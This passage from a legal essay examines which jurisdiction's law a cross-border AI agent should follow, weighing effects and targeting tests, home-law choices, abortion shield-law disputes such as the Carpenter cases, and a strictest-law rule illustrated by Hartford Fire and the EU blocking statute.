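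An agent following *Gutnick* would find out where a person lives and works, and check the defamation law there, before publishing anything about them. This precaution is sensible for an article about one businessman, but under a pure accessibility test the agent would have to check the law of nearly every country before posting even a restaurant review.

Svantesson's *(Private) International Law for a Digitalised World* lists the countries whose law might apply to an unflattering social media post about someone. They include the countries where the author and the subject are located, live or hold citizenship, the countries where friends read the post or anyone reads a repost, and perhaps the country where the platform stores it. Nobody can know the full list when posting. Svantesson calls this "hyperregulation", meaning that the applicable laws are too complex to obey in full, yet there is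 a real prospect that someone will enforce some of them. The problem is mostly confined to publishing, since a purchase or a private email isn't accessible to the world.

### Effects

The American effects test comes from *Calder v. Jones* (1984). The *National Enquirer*, based in Florida, ran a story alleging that the actress Shirley Jones drank too heavily to do her job. The Supreme Court allowed her to sue the writer and the editor in California because they had aimed the story at California and knew that she would suffer most of the harm there. Courts following *Calder* ask whether the defendant acted intentionally, expressly aimed the act at the state, and caused harm that the defendant knew would occur there.

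Harming someone who lives in a state is not enough on its own to allow a lawsuit there. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), a police officer in Atlanta seized cash from two travellers who lived in Nevada. The US Supreme Court held that they could not sue him in Nevada, even though they felt the loss there, because he had done nothing in that state.

Rome II's place-of-damage rule is a much purer effects test than *Calder*'s, since it applies whether or not anyone aimed at the place where the damage occurs. It protects victims better, but an agent can't easily follow it, because an agent that doesn't realise it is about to delete a stranger's files has no reason to look up the law where the stranger lives.

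### Targeting

*Zippo Manufacturing v. Zippo Dot Com* (1997) was an early attempt to infer a business's aim from its website. The Pennsylvania company that makes Zippo lighters sued a Californian internet news service over its use of the Zippo name. The federal trial court placed websites on a sliding scale. Doing business with a state's residents through a website gives courts there power over an out-of-state owner, but a passive site that only displays information does not. For sites in between, the court looks at how interactive and commercial they are. The news service had about 3,000 subscribers in Pennsylvania, so it had to defend itself there.

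The scale has become less useful now that most websites are interactive. A shopping agent is interactive and commercial wherever it operates, so its place on the scale doesn't help distinguish one state from another.

The Court of Justice of the European Union instead looked for signs of intent in *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), which combined two Austrian disputes. Mr Pammer, who lived in Austria, had booked a freighter voyage with a German company through an intermediary's website and got only part of his money back. Mr Heller, who lived in Germany, had booked a week at an Austrian hotel by email. According to EUbusiness, he found fault with the service and left without paying, and when the hotel sued in Austria, he argued that a consumer living in Germany could be sued only in Germany.

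Both cases depended on whether the business had "directed" its activity to the customer's home country. The court held that an accessible website does not prove this. There has to be evidence from before the contract that the business was minded to deal with consumers in that country. Naming the country as a market is clear evidence, and so is paying a search engine to help customers there find the site. The court also listed weaker signs that can count in combination:

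- an international type of business, such as tourism
- telephone numbers with the international code
- a web address ending in .com, .eu or another country's code
- directions to the premises from other countries
- a choice of languages or currencies beyond those the business normally uses at home
- mention of customers from various countries

An email or postal address isn't evidence of targeting. Letting customers order through the site doesn't settle the matter either, so the court in effect rejected the *Zippo* scale. It thought several signs pointed against the hotel but left the finding to the Austrian judges. Rome I's consumer rule also depends on targeting.

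Most of these signs are features of a shopfront, which an AI agent doesn't have. A language model writes German as readily as English, so a message in German is weak evidence that anyone planned to do business in Germany. The consumer rules also assume that a business is soliciting customers, whereas a shopping agent usually acts for the customer. The test works better when applied to the agent's deployer. A Colorado company that advertises its agent in Vienna and charges in euros is plainly targeting Austria.

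In the United States, the Ninth Circuit's *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025) has since moved the targeting test much closer to an effects test. Briskin, a Californian, used his iPhone to buy athletic wear from a California retailer. Shopify, a Canadian company, ran the checkout without its name appearing. Briskin alleged that Shopify put tracking cookies on his phone, built a profile of him and sold the data.

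Shopify argued that it operates nationwide, has only 8% of its merchants in California, and is indifferent to where shoppers are. Earlier Ninth Circuit cases had required some special focus on the state, known as "differential targeting". In a 10–1 decision, the court overruled them, reasoning that a company could otherwise direct its business at all 50 states and avoid being answerable in nearly all of them. A platform now "expressly aims" at a state if its contacts there are its own choice and not random or fortuitous. Shopify had conceded that its geolocation technology let it know the phone was in California. Thirty states and the District of Columbia supported jurisdiction. Reuters' *Shopify must face data privacy lawsuit in US* (2025) noted that the decision could make it easier for American courts to assert jurisdiction over internet platforms.

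Judge Callahan, dissenting, imagined Briskin viewing an item in California, paying for it while driving through Nevada and then browsing for wine in Oregon. All three states would probably have jurisdiction over Shopify. If he shopped on a plane, the parties might have to argue about which state he was flying over. The majority replied that the example was irrelevant because Shopify allegedly knew where Briskin's phone was. This reply is weak, since Shopify's software could track him just as well as he traveled from state to state.

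Under *Briskin*, a deployer that knows a user is in California is much more likely to be answerable there. This gives companies an incentive not to check where their users are, because a company that doesn't know can more easily argue that it targeted none of them. Courts can reduce this incentive by also considering what the company should have known, as the Ninth Circuit has done before.

In *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?*, the law professor Goldman reports that he couldn't tell his students how Shopify might avoid jurisdiction in California, or whether targeting everywhere differs from targeting nowhere. In January 2026 the trial court dismissed Briskin's claims, with a chance to amend them, because he hadn't supported his assumption that practices he learned of in 2021 were already in place when he made his purchase in 2019. The dismissal left the jurisdictional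 rule in place. According to the law firm Dechert, later decisions citing the rule have split. In one, a court in San Diego exercised jurisdiction over a Missouri bank and read *Briskin* to mean that even automated processes can be intentional. Deployers therefore shouldn't count on the defence that no human chose to target California.

### How far an order reaches

When a place's law applies, its courts must still decide whether an order should cover only people there or everyone. Svantesson points out that a worldwide order to a global platform bypasses the usual safeguard of foreign courts being able to refuse enforcement. Suppose a Dutch citizen posts something on an American site, and a Chinese court orders its removal worldwide, though the post is legal in both the Netherlands and the US. If the company complies, the post disappears in the Netherlands too, without anyone having applied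 Dutch law.

The Court of Justice ruled on the issue twice in autumn 2019. In *Google v CNIL*, the French data protection authority had fined Google for removing search results about people only from some national versions of its search engine. The court held that EU law requires removal across the EU but not worldwide, along with measures to discourage users in the EU from getting round it. It left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information. Nine days later, in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*, it held that the EU's E-Commerce Directive does not stop a court from ordering the worldwide removal of insults to an Austrian politician and equivalent posts. Treppoz adds that such orders may be strong if they can be enforced within the EU but quite weak if they depend on an American court.

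In *Google v Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from search results worldwide. The company was accused of selling a rival's technology as its own and had ignored court orders. A federal court in California then ruled that the order was unenforceable in the United States. Google went back to the Canadian courts, but a judge in British Columbia kept the order in place because the American ruling didn't forbid Google to comply with it.

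An Australian judge was more restrained in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024). After a man stabbed a bishop in a Sydney church, Australia's online safety regulator told X to remove videos of the attack. X hid them from users in Australia, much as a French court had wanted Yahoo to do with Nazi memorabilia in 2000. The regulator wanted them removed worldwide because Australians could bypass the block with a virtual private network. The judge refused to extend a temporary worldwide order. The statute required X to take reasonable steps, and he did not think it was reasonable for Australia to decide what people in every other country could watch. The regulator dropped the case the next month.

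Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is in a dispute with 4chan, an American message board with no British office. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers a foreign service if it has a significant number of UK users, targets the UK, or can be used in the UK and poses a material risk of significant harm to people there. Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to answer requests for information, and £520,000 more in March 2026, mostly for lacking age checks. 4chan's lawyer has said it won't pay, and the site has sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. British judges can order internet providers to block a site in Britain, but collecting the fines in America would be harder.

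A deployer could draw a rule from these cases that each country's law controls what happens to people in that country. Agents can often follow this rule, because an email has a known recipient and a purchase has a known buyer. But some acts can't be limited to one country, such as deleting a shared file, which removes it for users everywhere.

### Statutes that define their own reach

Some legislatures write the connecting test into the statute. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to companies established in the EU wherever they process the data. Article 3(2) extends it to companies elsewhere if they process data about people in the EU and the processing relates to offering those people goods or services or to monitoring their behaviour there.

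The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained in 2019 that a person counts as being in the EU if they are there at the time, whatever their nationality or home. The person must also be targeted. If an American on holiday in Europe uses a news app that its American publisher directs only at the US market, the GDPR does not apply. Similarly, Article 3(2) probably doesn't cover an American's agent that emails a French plumber for a quote, because the agent isn't offering the plumber anything. Article 3(2) probably would apply if the deployer kept a file on the plumber and tracked what he did online.

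The EU's AI Act reaches further. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The article does not mention targeting. Svantesson gives the example of an AI system outside Europe that generates new sounds for music software. If someone in the EU used the sounds, the Act would apply to the company even if it had never thought about Europe. The consequences would be mild, since this is not a high-risk use, but he finds the breadth hard to justify.

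Treppoz notes that recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU. On this narrower reading, the maker of the sounds is outside the Act unless it meant them for European users. A recital can guide how courts read an article but can't override it, so a cautious deployer wouldn't rely on this one. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models also give weight to a developer's intentions. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission treats that other company as the model's provider. But the guidelines cover models and don't settle when an agent's booking or email counts as output used in the EU.

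The Act can also affect what a company does outside the EU. Treppoz considers an Indian company that trains a model in Japan, where training needs no permission from copyright holders. If the company puts the model on the EU market, it must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

Treppoz worries that the EU claims a case on either of two grounds, establishment in the EU or a connection to its market. He accepts that EU law reaches abroad, since rules for cross-border cases always do. France's copyright rule for satellite broadcasts uses only the place from which the signal is sent to the satellite, so each broadcast would have one governing law if every country adopted it. If every country copied the EU, the Indian company would be subject to Indian law because it is established in India and to EU law because it sells in the EU, and the two might impose contradictory requirements.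 Obeying the law of every affected place has the same weakness, because it provides no way to choose between laws that conflict.

### Agents that don't choose their markets

These tests were designed for businesses that can choose where to trade. An Austrian hotel can stop advertising in Germany, and Kalshi can block sports trading in Nevada. A general-purpose agent starts with a task and finds out along the way whom it will affect.

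Suppose a user in Ohio asks an agent to find out who took a photograph and get permission to use it. After several searches, the agent learns that the photographer lives in Brazil. By then it has collected her personal data. If it emails her, it deliberately contacts someone in Brazil, though neither the user nor the deployer had Brazil in mind an hour earlier. The contact looks fortuitous from the deployer's side, but the agent's decision to send the email does not. *Briskin* doesn't settle whether the deployer's perspective or the agent's decision counts. Even the ruling against the Missouri bank involved a company that "actively chose to transmit" the data.

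One practical response is to check the law before each act instead of before entering a market. This works when the agent can identify the person it is about to affect, as it can with an email or a delivery. It doesn't help with accidents like the Munich deletion. It also requires collecting data about where people live, which may make yet another country's privacy law apply.

Svantesson's proposed "market sovereignty" test would reduce the number of laws an agent has to follow. He would have lawyers consider who controls the market instead of trying to locate persons, acts and things online. Under this test, a state has a justified claim over internet conduct if it can effectively take "market destroying measures" against the market the conduct relates to, for example by blocking a service or cutting off its payments. Svantesson sees signs of this thinking in Article 2(1) of the AI Act and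 in Australian rules on whether a company carries on business in Australia.

The test gives sensible results on how far orders should reach. Australia can close its own market to X but not Japan's, so its order should apply only in Australia. Britain can block 4chan in Britain, which supports Ofcom's claim to regulate what British users can access on the site. Deployers could also apply the test in advance, because they know where they sell their agents.

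However, this test gives most weight to states with large markets. The threat of losing a small country's customers may do little to deter a company, although people there need protection just as much. The test is also of little use when no market is involved. The Colorado company wasn't selling anything in Germany when its agent deleted the archive, yet the architects' claim to German protection was the best argument for following the law of every place targeted or affected.

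Svantesson accepts that the test needs safeguards, and again proposes a substantial connection and a legitimate interest, with some way to balance the interests involved. In *A Private (International) Law Perspective*, Muir Watt (2015) had already criticised his use of the first two ideas in a broader theory of jurisdiction. She wrote that American conflict-of-laws scholars had reached the same ideas by the early 1970s, and that expecting them to be easier to apply than territory was an illusion. Her criticism also applies to the safeguards, because a deployer can list its markets but would still have to guess whether a court will consider a state's interest legitimate.

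### The travelling user

This view gives the Nevada resident in London a clearer answer than choice of law did. Virginia law does not apply, because the agent affects nobody there by running a browser in a data centre. Nevada law probably does not apply either. She may feel the loss at home if her team is beaten, but the travellers in *Walden* also felt their loss in Nevada, and that was not enough to give its courts jurisdiction. The exchange also blocks sports trading in Nevada if it follows Kalshi's practice. A broad effects test could still make Nevada law apply, and the state's regulators might still object to a deployer that markets betting agents to its residents.

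British law applies because she is in London when she bets. Any offence would be the exchange's, not hers, but the Gambling Act exists partly to protect people in Britain from unlicensed operators. To respect that protection, the agent shouldn't buy unless the exchange has the British gambling licence or financial authorisation that the contract requires. It should also tell the exchange where she is, because an order sent from Virginia wouldn't otherwise show that she is in Britain.

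A British licence might not be enough to make the purchase legal. The agent deliberately sends its order to New York, so federal law and New York law count too, and the courts have not settled whether New York can apply its gambling law to the exchange.

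## Following one home law

If an agent obeys the law of every place it affects, its list of laws grows with each new person it deals with. A deployer could instead pick one law and have the agent follow it everywhere. The options are the law of the provider's country, the law of the place where the user lives, and a law specified in a contract.

The best argument for a single law is that developers can build and test an agent against it. A test is useful only if someone knows the right answer in advance. If an agent follows Irish law, Irish lawyers can write the tests, mark the answers and update the tests when the Irish parliament changes a statute. If the applicable law depends on where the user lives, where she is now and where the counterparty is, the 50 American states alone produce 125,000 combinations, and for some of these no lawyer could mark the answer with confidence. A fixed law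 also lets outsiders find out which rules the agent is supposed to follow and check whether it followed them.

This argument doesn't quite prove that an agent has to follow only one law. Testing requires developers to know the law in advance, but a fixed table of several laws could also meet that requirement. A home law can also be unsettled. For example, an agent that follows only New York law still has no firm answer on sports event contracts.

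### The provider's law

The European Union has applied the law of the provider's home country to online services since 2000. Under the country-of-origin rule in Article 3 of its E-Commerce Directive, each member state supervises online services whose providers are established on its territory. Other member states may not restrict those services for reasons within the "coordinated field", which is roughly the rules on starting and running an online business.

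Austria tested the limits of the home-law approach in 2021 with a law that required communication platforms to set up procedures for reporting and checking possibly illegal content. Fines could reach €10 million, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. Lacourt (2023), in *CJEU judgment*, reports that the Austrian regulator, KommAustria, declared that the law applied to three services, which Google, Meta and TikTok provided from Ireland. The companies objected that only Ireland could impose such duties on them.

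The Court of Justice agreed with the companies. In *Google Ireland*, it held that a member state may not impose "general and abstract obligations" on a platform established in another member state, according to its press release, *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023). The part of the reasoning most relevant to agents, highlighted by the law firm Baker McKenzie, is that providers would otherwise have to obey both their home law and the law of each country they served.

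The directive still lets Austria act against a particular service, under strict conditions, for reasons such as public health and consumer protection. Austria must normally ask the home state to act first. The directive also leaves consumer contracts and copyright outside the country-of-origin rule, and it doesn't apply to betting at all. Providers established outside the EU don't benefit from the directive. So even among countries that share a legislature and a supreme court, the provider's home law covers only part of what an agent might do.

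If one law governs everything a provider does, the provider has a reason to move somewhere lenient. *In Principle*, a Polish legal publication, notes that Airbnb and Google operate in the EU through Irish subsidiaries and Amazon through one in Luxembourg. Their location is weak evidence that they wanted lenient laws, since companies also choose a country for its taxes or language. A privacy case against WhatsApp is better evidence that the choice of home country matters. The GDPR is the same everywhere in the EU, but the regulator in a company's home country takes the lead. In December 2020 the Irish regulator proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million. Regulators elsewhere objected, the European Data Protection Board told the Irish regulator to reconsider, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million.

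A home country may also protect its companies from foreign courts. Many online casinos hold licences from Malta. In 2023 Malta required its courts to refuse to enforce certain foreign judgments against those licence holders.

An AI company could probably move more easily than a casino. The E-Commerce Directive partly addresses this by defining establishment as actually operating from a fixed place, which servers alone don't satisfy. A limit for an agent could likewise specify the country where the deployer's managers work. That would prevent a company from changing its governing law by moving only on paper, but it could still choose its law by relocating its managers.

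### The user's home law

The user's home law is harder to manipulate because people rarely move to get a more permissive shopping agent, although they can lie about where they live. The user also has more reason to obey it, since she can vote on it and probably knows roughly what it forbids. The deployer only has to ask her once where she lives.

A 2017 EU regulation applies this idea to subscribers who travel. Someone who pays for a streaming service at home can keep using it while temporarily in another member state, and the law treats her as if she were watching at home. This works because the regulation binds both the copyright holders and every member state. No comparable agreement treats a Nevada resident in London as if she were in Nevada.

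### A law chosen by contract

Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent could consult, among other sources, agreements that specify an applicable law. Most users of commercial agents have already accepted such an agreement. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's terms of use and Anthropic's consumer terms both specified California law for American users.

In the same documents, OpenAI required users to comply with "all applicable laws", and Anthropic prohibited any use that violates an applicable law or regulation. Neither explained how to work out which places' laws apply. Both companies chose California law for disputes with their customers, but they didn't rely on it to decide what customers may lawfully do with the product, which suggests that their lawyers didn't think it could settle that question.

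### Johnson and Post against Goldsmith

Lawyers argued in the 1990s about whether people online could opt out of territorial law by agreement. In *Law and Borders* (1996), David Johnson and David Post gave four reasons why law had followed borders: governments have power over people and things in their territory, the effects of an act are mostly local, a government's legitimacy comes from the people it governs, and a physical border gives notice that the rules are about to change. Johnson and Post argued that the internet undermines all four, because a message travels as easily to another continent as next door and the sender often can't tell where it is going.

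Johnson and Post proposed that the law treat cyberspace as a separate place, which people knowingly enter through a screen and usually a password. The people who ran online services would set the rules and expel anyone who broke them. Users who disliked the rules could leave for another service. They compared this to the Law Merchant, the rules that medieval traders developed for themselves. Territorial governments would mostly defer to the new rules, but not where their vital interests were at stake.

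Jack Goldsmith's *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998) replied to the people he called "regulation skeptics". He argued that online transactions, like telephone calls, involve real people in different territories, and that choice of law already handles such calls. A country may regulate harm that people suffer within its borders, even if this affects people abroad, because leaving the matter to the other country also has effects across borders. He added that people online need not fear every country's law, because a country can usually enforce its rules only against people with a presence or assets there.

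Goldsmith also distinguished default laws, which parties can replace by agreement, from mandatory laws, which they can't. He accepted that online communities could write their own rules in place of default laws. But many mandatory laws protect weaker parties or outsiders, and an agreement between two people is a poor reason to remove a third person's protection.

Post replied in 2002 that Goldsmith had ignored scale. Cross-border dealings had once been rare enough that the law could treat them as exceptions, but online they were routine.

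Courts have mostly taken Goldsmith's side, as the High Court of Australia did when it let Gutnick sue in Victoria. AI agents strengthen Post's point about scale, because one agent can deal with people in dozens of countries in an afternoon. But they weaken the argument from consent, because the people an agent affects may not have chosen to take part. Someone who joined a discussion board in 1996 knew she had joined and could leave, whereas the Munich architects had not joined anything when a Colorado company's agent deleted their archive.

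### Where a home law stops

The Colorado company's contracts with its customers and with the agent's developer don't bind the architects, because the architects aren't parties to them. Even when two parties validly choose the law for a tort under Rome II, their choice can't reduce anyone else's rights.

Consumers keep some protections whatever law their contract chooses, as under Rome I's consumer rule. In a 2016 case brought by an Austrian consumer association, the Court of Justice held that a clause like Amazon's, which chose Luxembourg law, is unfair if it gives customers the impression that only Luxembourg law applies to them. An agent that told an Austrian user that only Luxembourg law applied would give the same false impression.

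Criminal law is the firmest limit. A prosecutor isn't a party to the contract, and two people can't exempt themselves from a state's criminal code by agreement.

### Shield laws and the Carpenter cases

American abortion law is the best test of home law, because two states apply opposite rules to the same act. ABC News' *3 GOP states go to US Supreme Court* (2026) reports that thirteen states ban abortion at all stages of pregnancy, and that eight others have telehealth shield laws, which protect providers who prescribe abortion pills to patients in states with bans. Shield laws generally bar a state's agencies, courts and others from cooperating with out-of-state actions over the care they cover, according to the Network for Public Health Law.

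Texas sued Margaret Carpenter, a doctor in Ulster County, New York, for prescribing abortion pills by telehealth to a woman in the Dallas area. She didn't appear, and on 13 February 2025 a court in Collin County, Texas, entered a default judgment against her. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Texas v. Bruck* records that the court held her liable for practising medicine in Texas without a licence and for prescribing the pills. The court ordered her to stop both. With fees and costs, she owed $113,219.59, plus 7.5% interest a year.

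To collect the money in New York, Texas needed a New York court to adopt the judgment. Taylor Bruck, the acting county clerk, refused in March and again in July to file the papers. He cited section 837-x of New York's Executive Law, which forbids state and local employees to use public resources to help impose liability for "legally protected health activity occurring in this state". Texas then asked a New York court to order him to accept the papers.

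Texas relied on the Full Faith and Credit Clause of the US Constitution, which requires each state to honour the others' court judgments. The State of Texas' *Petitioner's Memorandum of Law in Support of Petition Pursuant to Article 78* (2025) cites Supreme Court decisions holding that a final judgment has nationwide force and that a state can't refuse it on grounds of public policy. Penal judgments are an old exception, but Texas argued that its judgment came from a civil case and created an ordinary debt, and that the order to stop treating Texans without a licence didn't punish anyone. Texas also argued that New York's own procedural rules let a clerk reject a filing only where a statute specifically directs it, and that section 837-x doesn't specifically mention court filings.

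Bruck's lawyers, Emery Celli Brinckerhoff Abady Ward & Maazel, answered in their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Respondent's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the clerk had a duty to refuse the papers, because processing them would have used public staff and money to help penalise a New York doctor, which section 837-x forbids. They also argued that Texas had raised the constitutional question too late, in its brief rather than its petition. If the court reached that question, they said, the penal exception applied, because the judgment imposed a $100,000 civil penalty under Texas's abortion ban.

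Precedent supports both sides of the penal question. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court asked whether a law punishes an offence against the public or compensates an injured person, and here the penalty goes to the State of Texas, not to the patient. But in 1935 the Court required one state's courts to honour another's judgment for unpaid taxes, which also go to the public.

Justice David Gandin dismissed Texas's case on 31 October 2025. According to the Clearinghouse, he held that section 837-x covers all local employees and all uses of public resources, so it didn't need to name county clerks. Texas had also argued that its judgment didn't state that the doctor was in New York when she acted, but he replied that Texas's petition described a New York physician providing pills by telehealth. He found that no constitutional challenge was properly before him, so he didn't decide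 whether New York must honour the judgment. Texas appealed, and New York's attorney general cross-appealed because the judge had refused to let her join the case. Both appeals were pending in April 2026.

In January 2025 a Louisiana grand jury indicted Carpenter over pills for a teenager, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, refused to extradite her. The Constitution requires states to hand over someone who has fled from justice, but New York argues that a doctor who was never in Louisiana can't have fled from it. Louisiana argues that the crime took place where the patient received the drugs, and that staying outside the state shouldn't put a person beyond its law.

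Governors can change such decisions. California's governor also refused to send Louisiana a doctor, but *Lawmakers Look To Make Abortion Shield Laws Less Dependent on Who's Governor* (Fortiér, 2026) reported in July that one candidate to succeed him had promised to honour such requests. A bill before California's legislature would require governors to refuse. Texas has also changed course, dropping suits against providers in California and Delaware on 20 November 2026, according to *Texas drops abortion pill suits against out-of-state providers* (Runnels, 2026). Its incoming attorney general has pledged not to bring more. But a Texas statute also lets private citizens sue, and a Galveston County man is suing one of the same Californian doctors. If he wins, California may find it harder to call the judgment penal, because a private person brought the suit.

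On 30 September 2026, Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama asked the US Supreme Court to strike down the shield laws of New York, Massachusetts and California. Their *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint* argues that these laws violate the Full Faith and Credit Clause, the equal sovereignty of the states, the federal common law of public nuisance, and the Commerce Clause's limits on state laws. The three states cite a report that about 1,000 abortions a month take place in Louisiana despite the state's ban, and say the shield-law states are making abortion policy for the whole country. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, replied that the three states want to impose their bans on New York and punish its doctors for care that is legal there. The Court can hear disputes between states directly but rarely does. The law professor Mary Ziegler told ABC News that the three states would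 have a stronger case if they had first gone to the highest court of a shield-law state.

### An agent told to follow "local law"

Suppose a New York clinic uses an AI agent to take requests and send prescriptions to a pharmacy, and has told it simply to follow local law. A woman in Houston asks for abortion pills. The agent may send the prescription if "local" means where the doctor is, but must refuse if it means where the patient is. Both readings are natural, and New York and Texas officials would each regard a different one as obviously right.

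Texas argued about what its judgment recorded, but the underlying dispute is over where the care occurred. New York places it where the doctor works, and Texas places it where the patient receives it. An agent could therefore know exactly where Carpenter and her patient were and still not know which state's law was the local one.

Telling the agent to follow New York law would give it an answer that the clinic could test. The clinic would also know the risks from the case of Carpenter, whose debt grows by about $8,500 a year and who could be arrested if she travelled to Louisiana. New York's refusal to cooperate protects her at home, but no state has a shield law for shopping agents, so most deployers who followed only their home law would lack this protection.

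Even a shield law may not fit an agent well. New York's shield law, as enacted in 2023, protected providers who were physically present in the state. If the clinic's agent sent a prescription automatically while the doctor was on holiday in Florida, a court would have to decide whether the protection still applied.

A home law also can't settle a transaction between two agents with different home laws. If the woman in Houston had her own agent that followed Texas law, it might refuse to send a request that the clinic's agent would accept. This could happen even if each developer had tested its agent thoroughly and found no fault.

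### The travelling user

For the Nevada resident in London, the provider's law depends on which company counts as the provider. If the provider is a deployer in California, the agent probably shouldn't buy. California hasn't legalised sports betting, and the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings cover California, has held that federal law probably doesn't displace state gambling rules for these contracts. If the provider is the exchange, its home law is New York and federal law, which is still in dispute. An Irish deployer couldn't rely on the country-of-origin rule, because Britain has left the EU and the directive excludes betting anyway.

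A choice-of-law clause could settle whether the exchange owes her money, but not whether anyone commits an offence by selling her the contract.

Her home law gives the firmest answer. Nevada requires a licence to take sports bets, and an exchange in Kalshi's position has none, so the agent doesn't buy. But "follow Nevada law" could mean two things. The agent could apply Nevada's rules as if she were at home, but then it would also have to refuse to place a bet for her with a licensed London bookmaker, unless the bookmaker held a Nevada licence too. Or it could apply Nevada's rules only where Nevada does, and they may not extend to a bet that someone places in London. Home law might then forbid nothing, and the agent could go ahead without checking whether the exchange may serve customers in Britain.

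## Obeying the strictest law that might apply

An AI agent could avoid choosing a law by acting only when every law that might apply allows the act. If Nevada, English, New York and Virginia law all allow a purchase, nobody has to decide which of the four governs it.

The other views depend on questions that courts haven't settled, such as where a telehealth prescription takes place. An agent following this rule complies with the law however a court answers them. A doctor who prescribes only what New York and Texas both allow doesn't need to know which state the treatment happened in. The rule also protects the people the agent affects. The Munich architects would keep the protection of German law even if a court later decided that Colorado law governed the deletion. People who will never agree on whose law applies can still agree that the agent broke neither side's law. For most tasks the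 rule is only a small inconvenience, because the agent can use another shop or ask its principal to wait.

### The rule stated formally

Suppose that n legal systems might apply. For each system i, let Fᵢ be the set of acts it forbids and Rᵢ the set of acts it requires. The agent combines them:

- F = F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ
- R = R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

An agent that obeys the strictest law that might apply must do every act that any of the possible legal systems requires (R) and no act that any of them forbids (F). This is possible only if no act is in both R and F. Even then, the agent may be unable to perform two duties together. For example, courts in two countries could each order it to deliver the only original of a document.

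One country's rule may be the strictest, as with a minimum age, but when each country's rule is stricter in a different way, the agent has to follow a combination of rules that no legislature enacted. Suppose one country lets people record a call if one party consents but makes them delete the recording after 30 days, while another requires everyone's consent but sets no time limit. The agent has to get everyone's consent and delete the recording after 30 days.

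Someone still has to use connecting factors to decide which laws "might apply". But a rough list will do, because adding a law by mistake only makes the agent more cautious.

### Hartford Fire

The US Supreme Court set a similar test for American antitrust law in *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs accused American insurers and London reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) of conspiring to change the terms of American liability policies. The reinsurers had allegedly agreed not to reinsure certain environmental policies, which drove those policies off the market, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*. The reinsurers argued that their coordination was lawful in Britain, where most of it took place.

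The trial judge weighed seven factors and dismissed the claims because of the conflict with English law and policy. The appeals court weighed the same factors, found that only one favoured dismissal, and reinstated the claims.

Five of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the only substantial question was whether there was a "true conflict" between American and British law, so they didn't weigh the factors. They found no conflict because the reinsurers didn't argue that British law required anything American law prohibited, or that complying with both was otherwise impossible. In the notation above, the acts Britain required and the acts America forbade didn't overlap, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries by not conspiring.

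Justice Scalia, writing for the other four, weighed factors and found that they clearly favoured Britain. Transnational Litigation Blog shows that he quoted the parts of the factors that pointed to Britain and left out those that pointed to the United States. The majority's test is harder to manipulate, because a court can usually tell whether someone can obey two laws at once by reading them.

The majority was deciding whether an American court should decline to hear a case, not how companies should behave, and it left open whether a court may ever decline for such reasons. Its test also gives no weight to permissions. If one country deliberately allows an activity and another bans it, there is no conflict under the test, and the ban prevails.

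American courts sometimes excuse violations of American law that foreign law required. The Second Circuit, for example, dismissed price-fixing claims against Chinese vitamin C companies because Chinese law required them to coordinate their prices. Transnational Litigation Blog considers this too generous. It argues that the companies should have had to show that they were likely to face severe sanctions for disobeying Chinese law and had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

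### Colliding duties

The EU's blocking statute creates the kind of conflict that was missing in *Hartford Fire*. The Court of Justice's *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021) concerned an Iranian state-owned bank whose German branch bought phone and internet services from Telekom and always paid on time. On 5 November 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on anyone in the world who traded with certain Iranian companies, including the bank. Eleven days later Telekom, whose corporate group earned about half its turnover in the United States, cancelled the contracts with immediate effect.

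Article 5 of the blocking statute bans compliance with the listed American laws even "by deliberate omission". The court held that this ban applies even if no American authority has ordered a company to do anything, according to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021). A company may still end a contract with a sanctioned customer without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company was complying with the sanctions, it has to prove that it wasn't. If it can't, a German court may annul the cancellation, provided this doesn't cause the company disproportionate loss.

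So Telekom may cancel because the customer is unprofitable, but not in order to comply with American sanctions. The formal rule can't represent this distinction because its sets contain acts and not the reasons for them. An agent built to follow the strictest law would be especially exposed, because it would be instructed to obey the American sanctions, which is the reason Article 5 forbids, and its logs could prove that it had done so. Doing nothing isn't a safe default either, since a deliberate omission can also break the law.

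The statute does let the European Commission authorise a company to comply with the American law if disobeying it would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's. A deployer could have its agent hold such transactions while a human applies for authorisation. However, the German court that referred the case expected the Commission to grant few authorisations, and thought the risk of economic loss would not be enough on its own.

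The list of conflicts can also change quickly. On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences and which every EU country has joined. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the Commission to use the blocking statute before a temporary American licence expires. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a campaign network, explains in its *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) that the Commission would do this by adding the American executive order to the statute's annex. On 4 December the EU's justice commissioner gave no clear answer on whether this would happen, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor* (2026). One of the American exemptions ends on 7 April 2027.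 For now, a Dutch bank's agent can refuse the court's payments without breaking the blocking statute, but that refusal could become illegal if the Commission acts.

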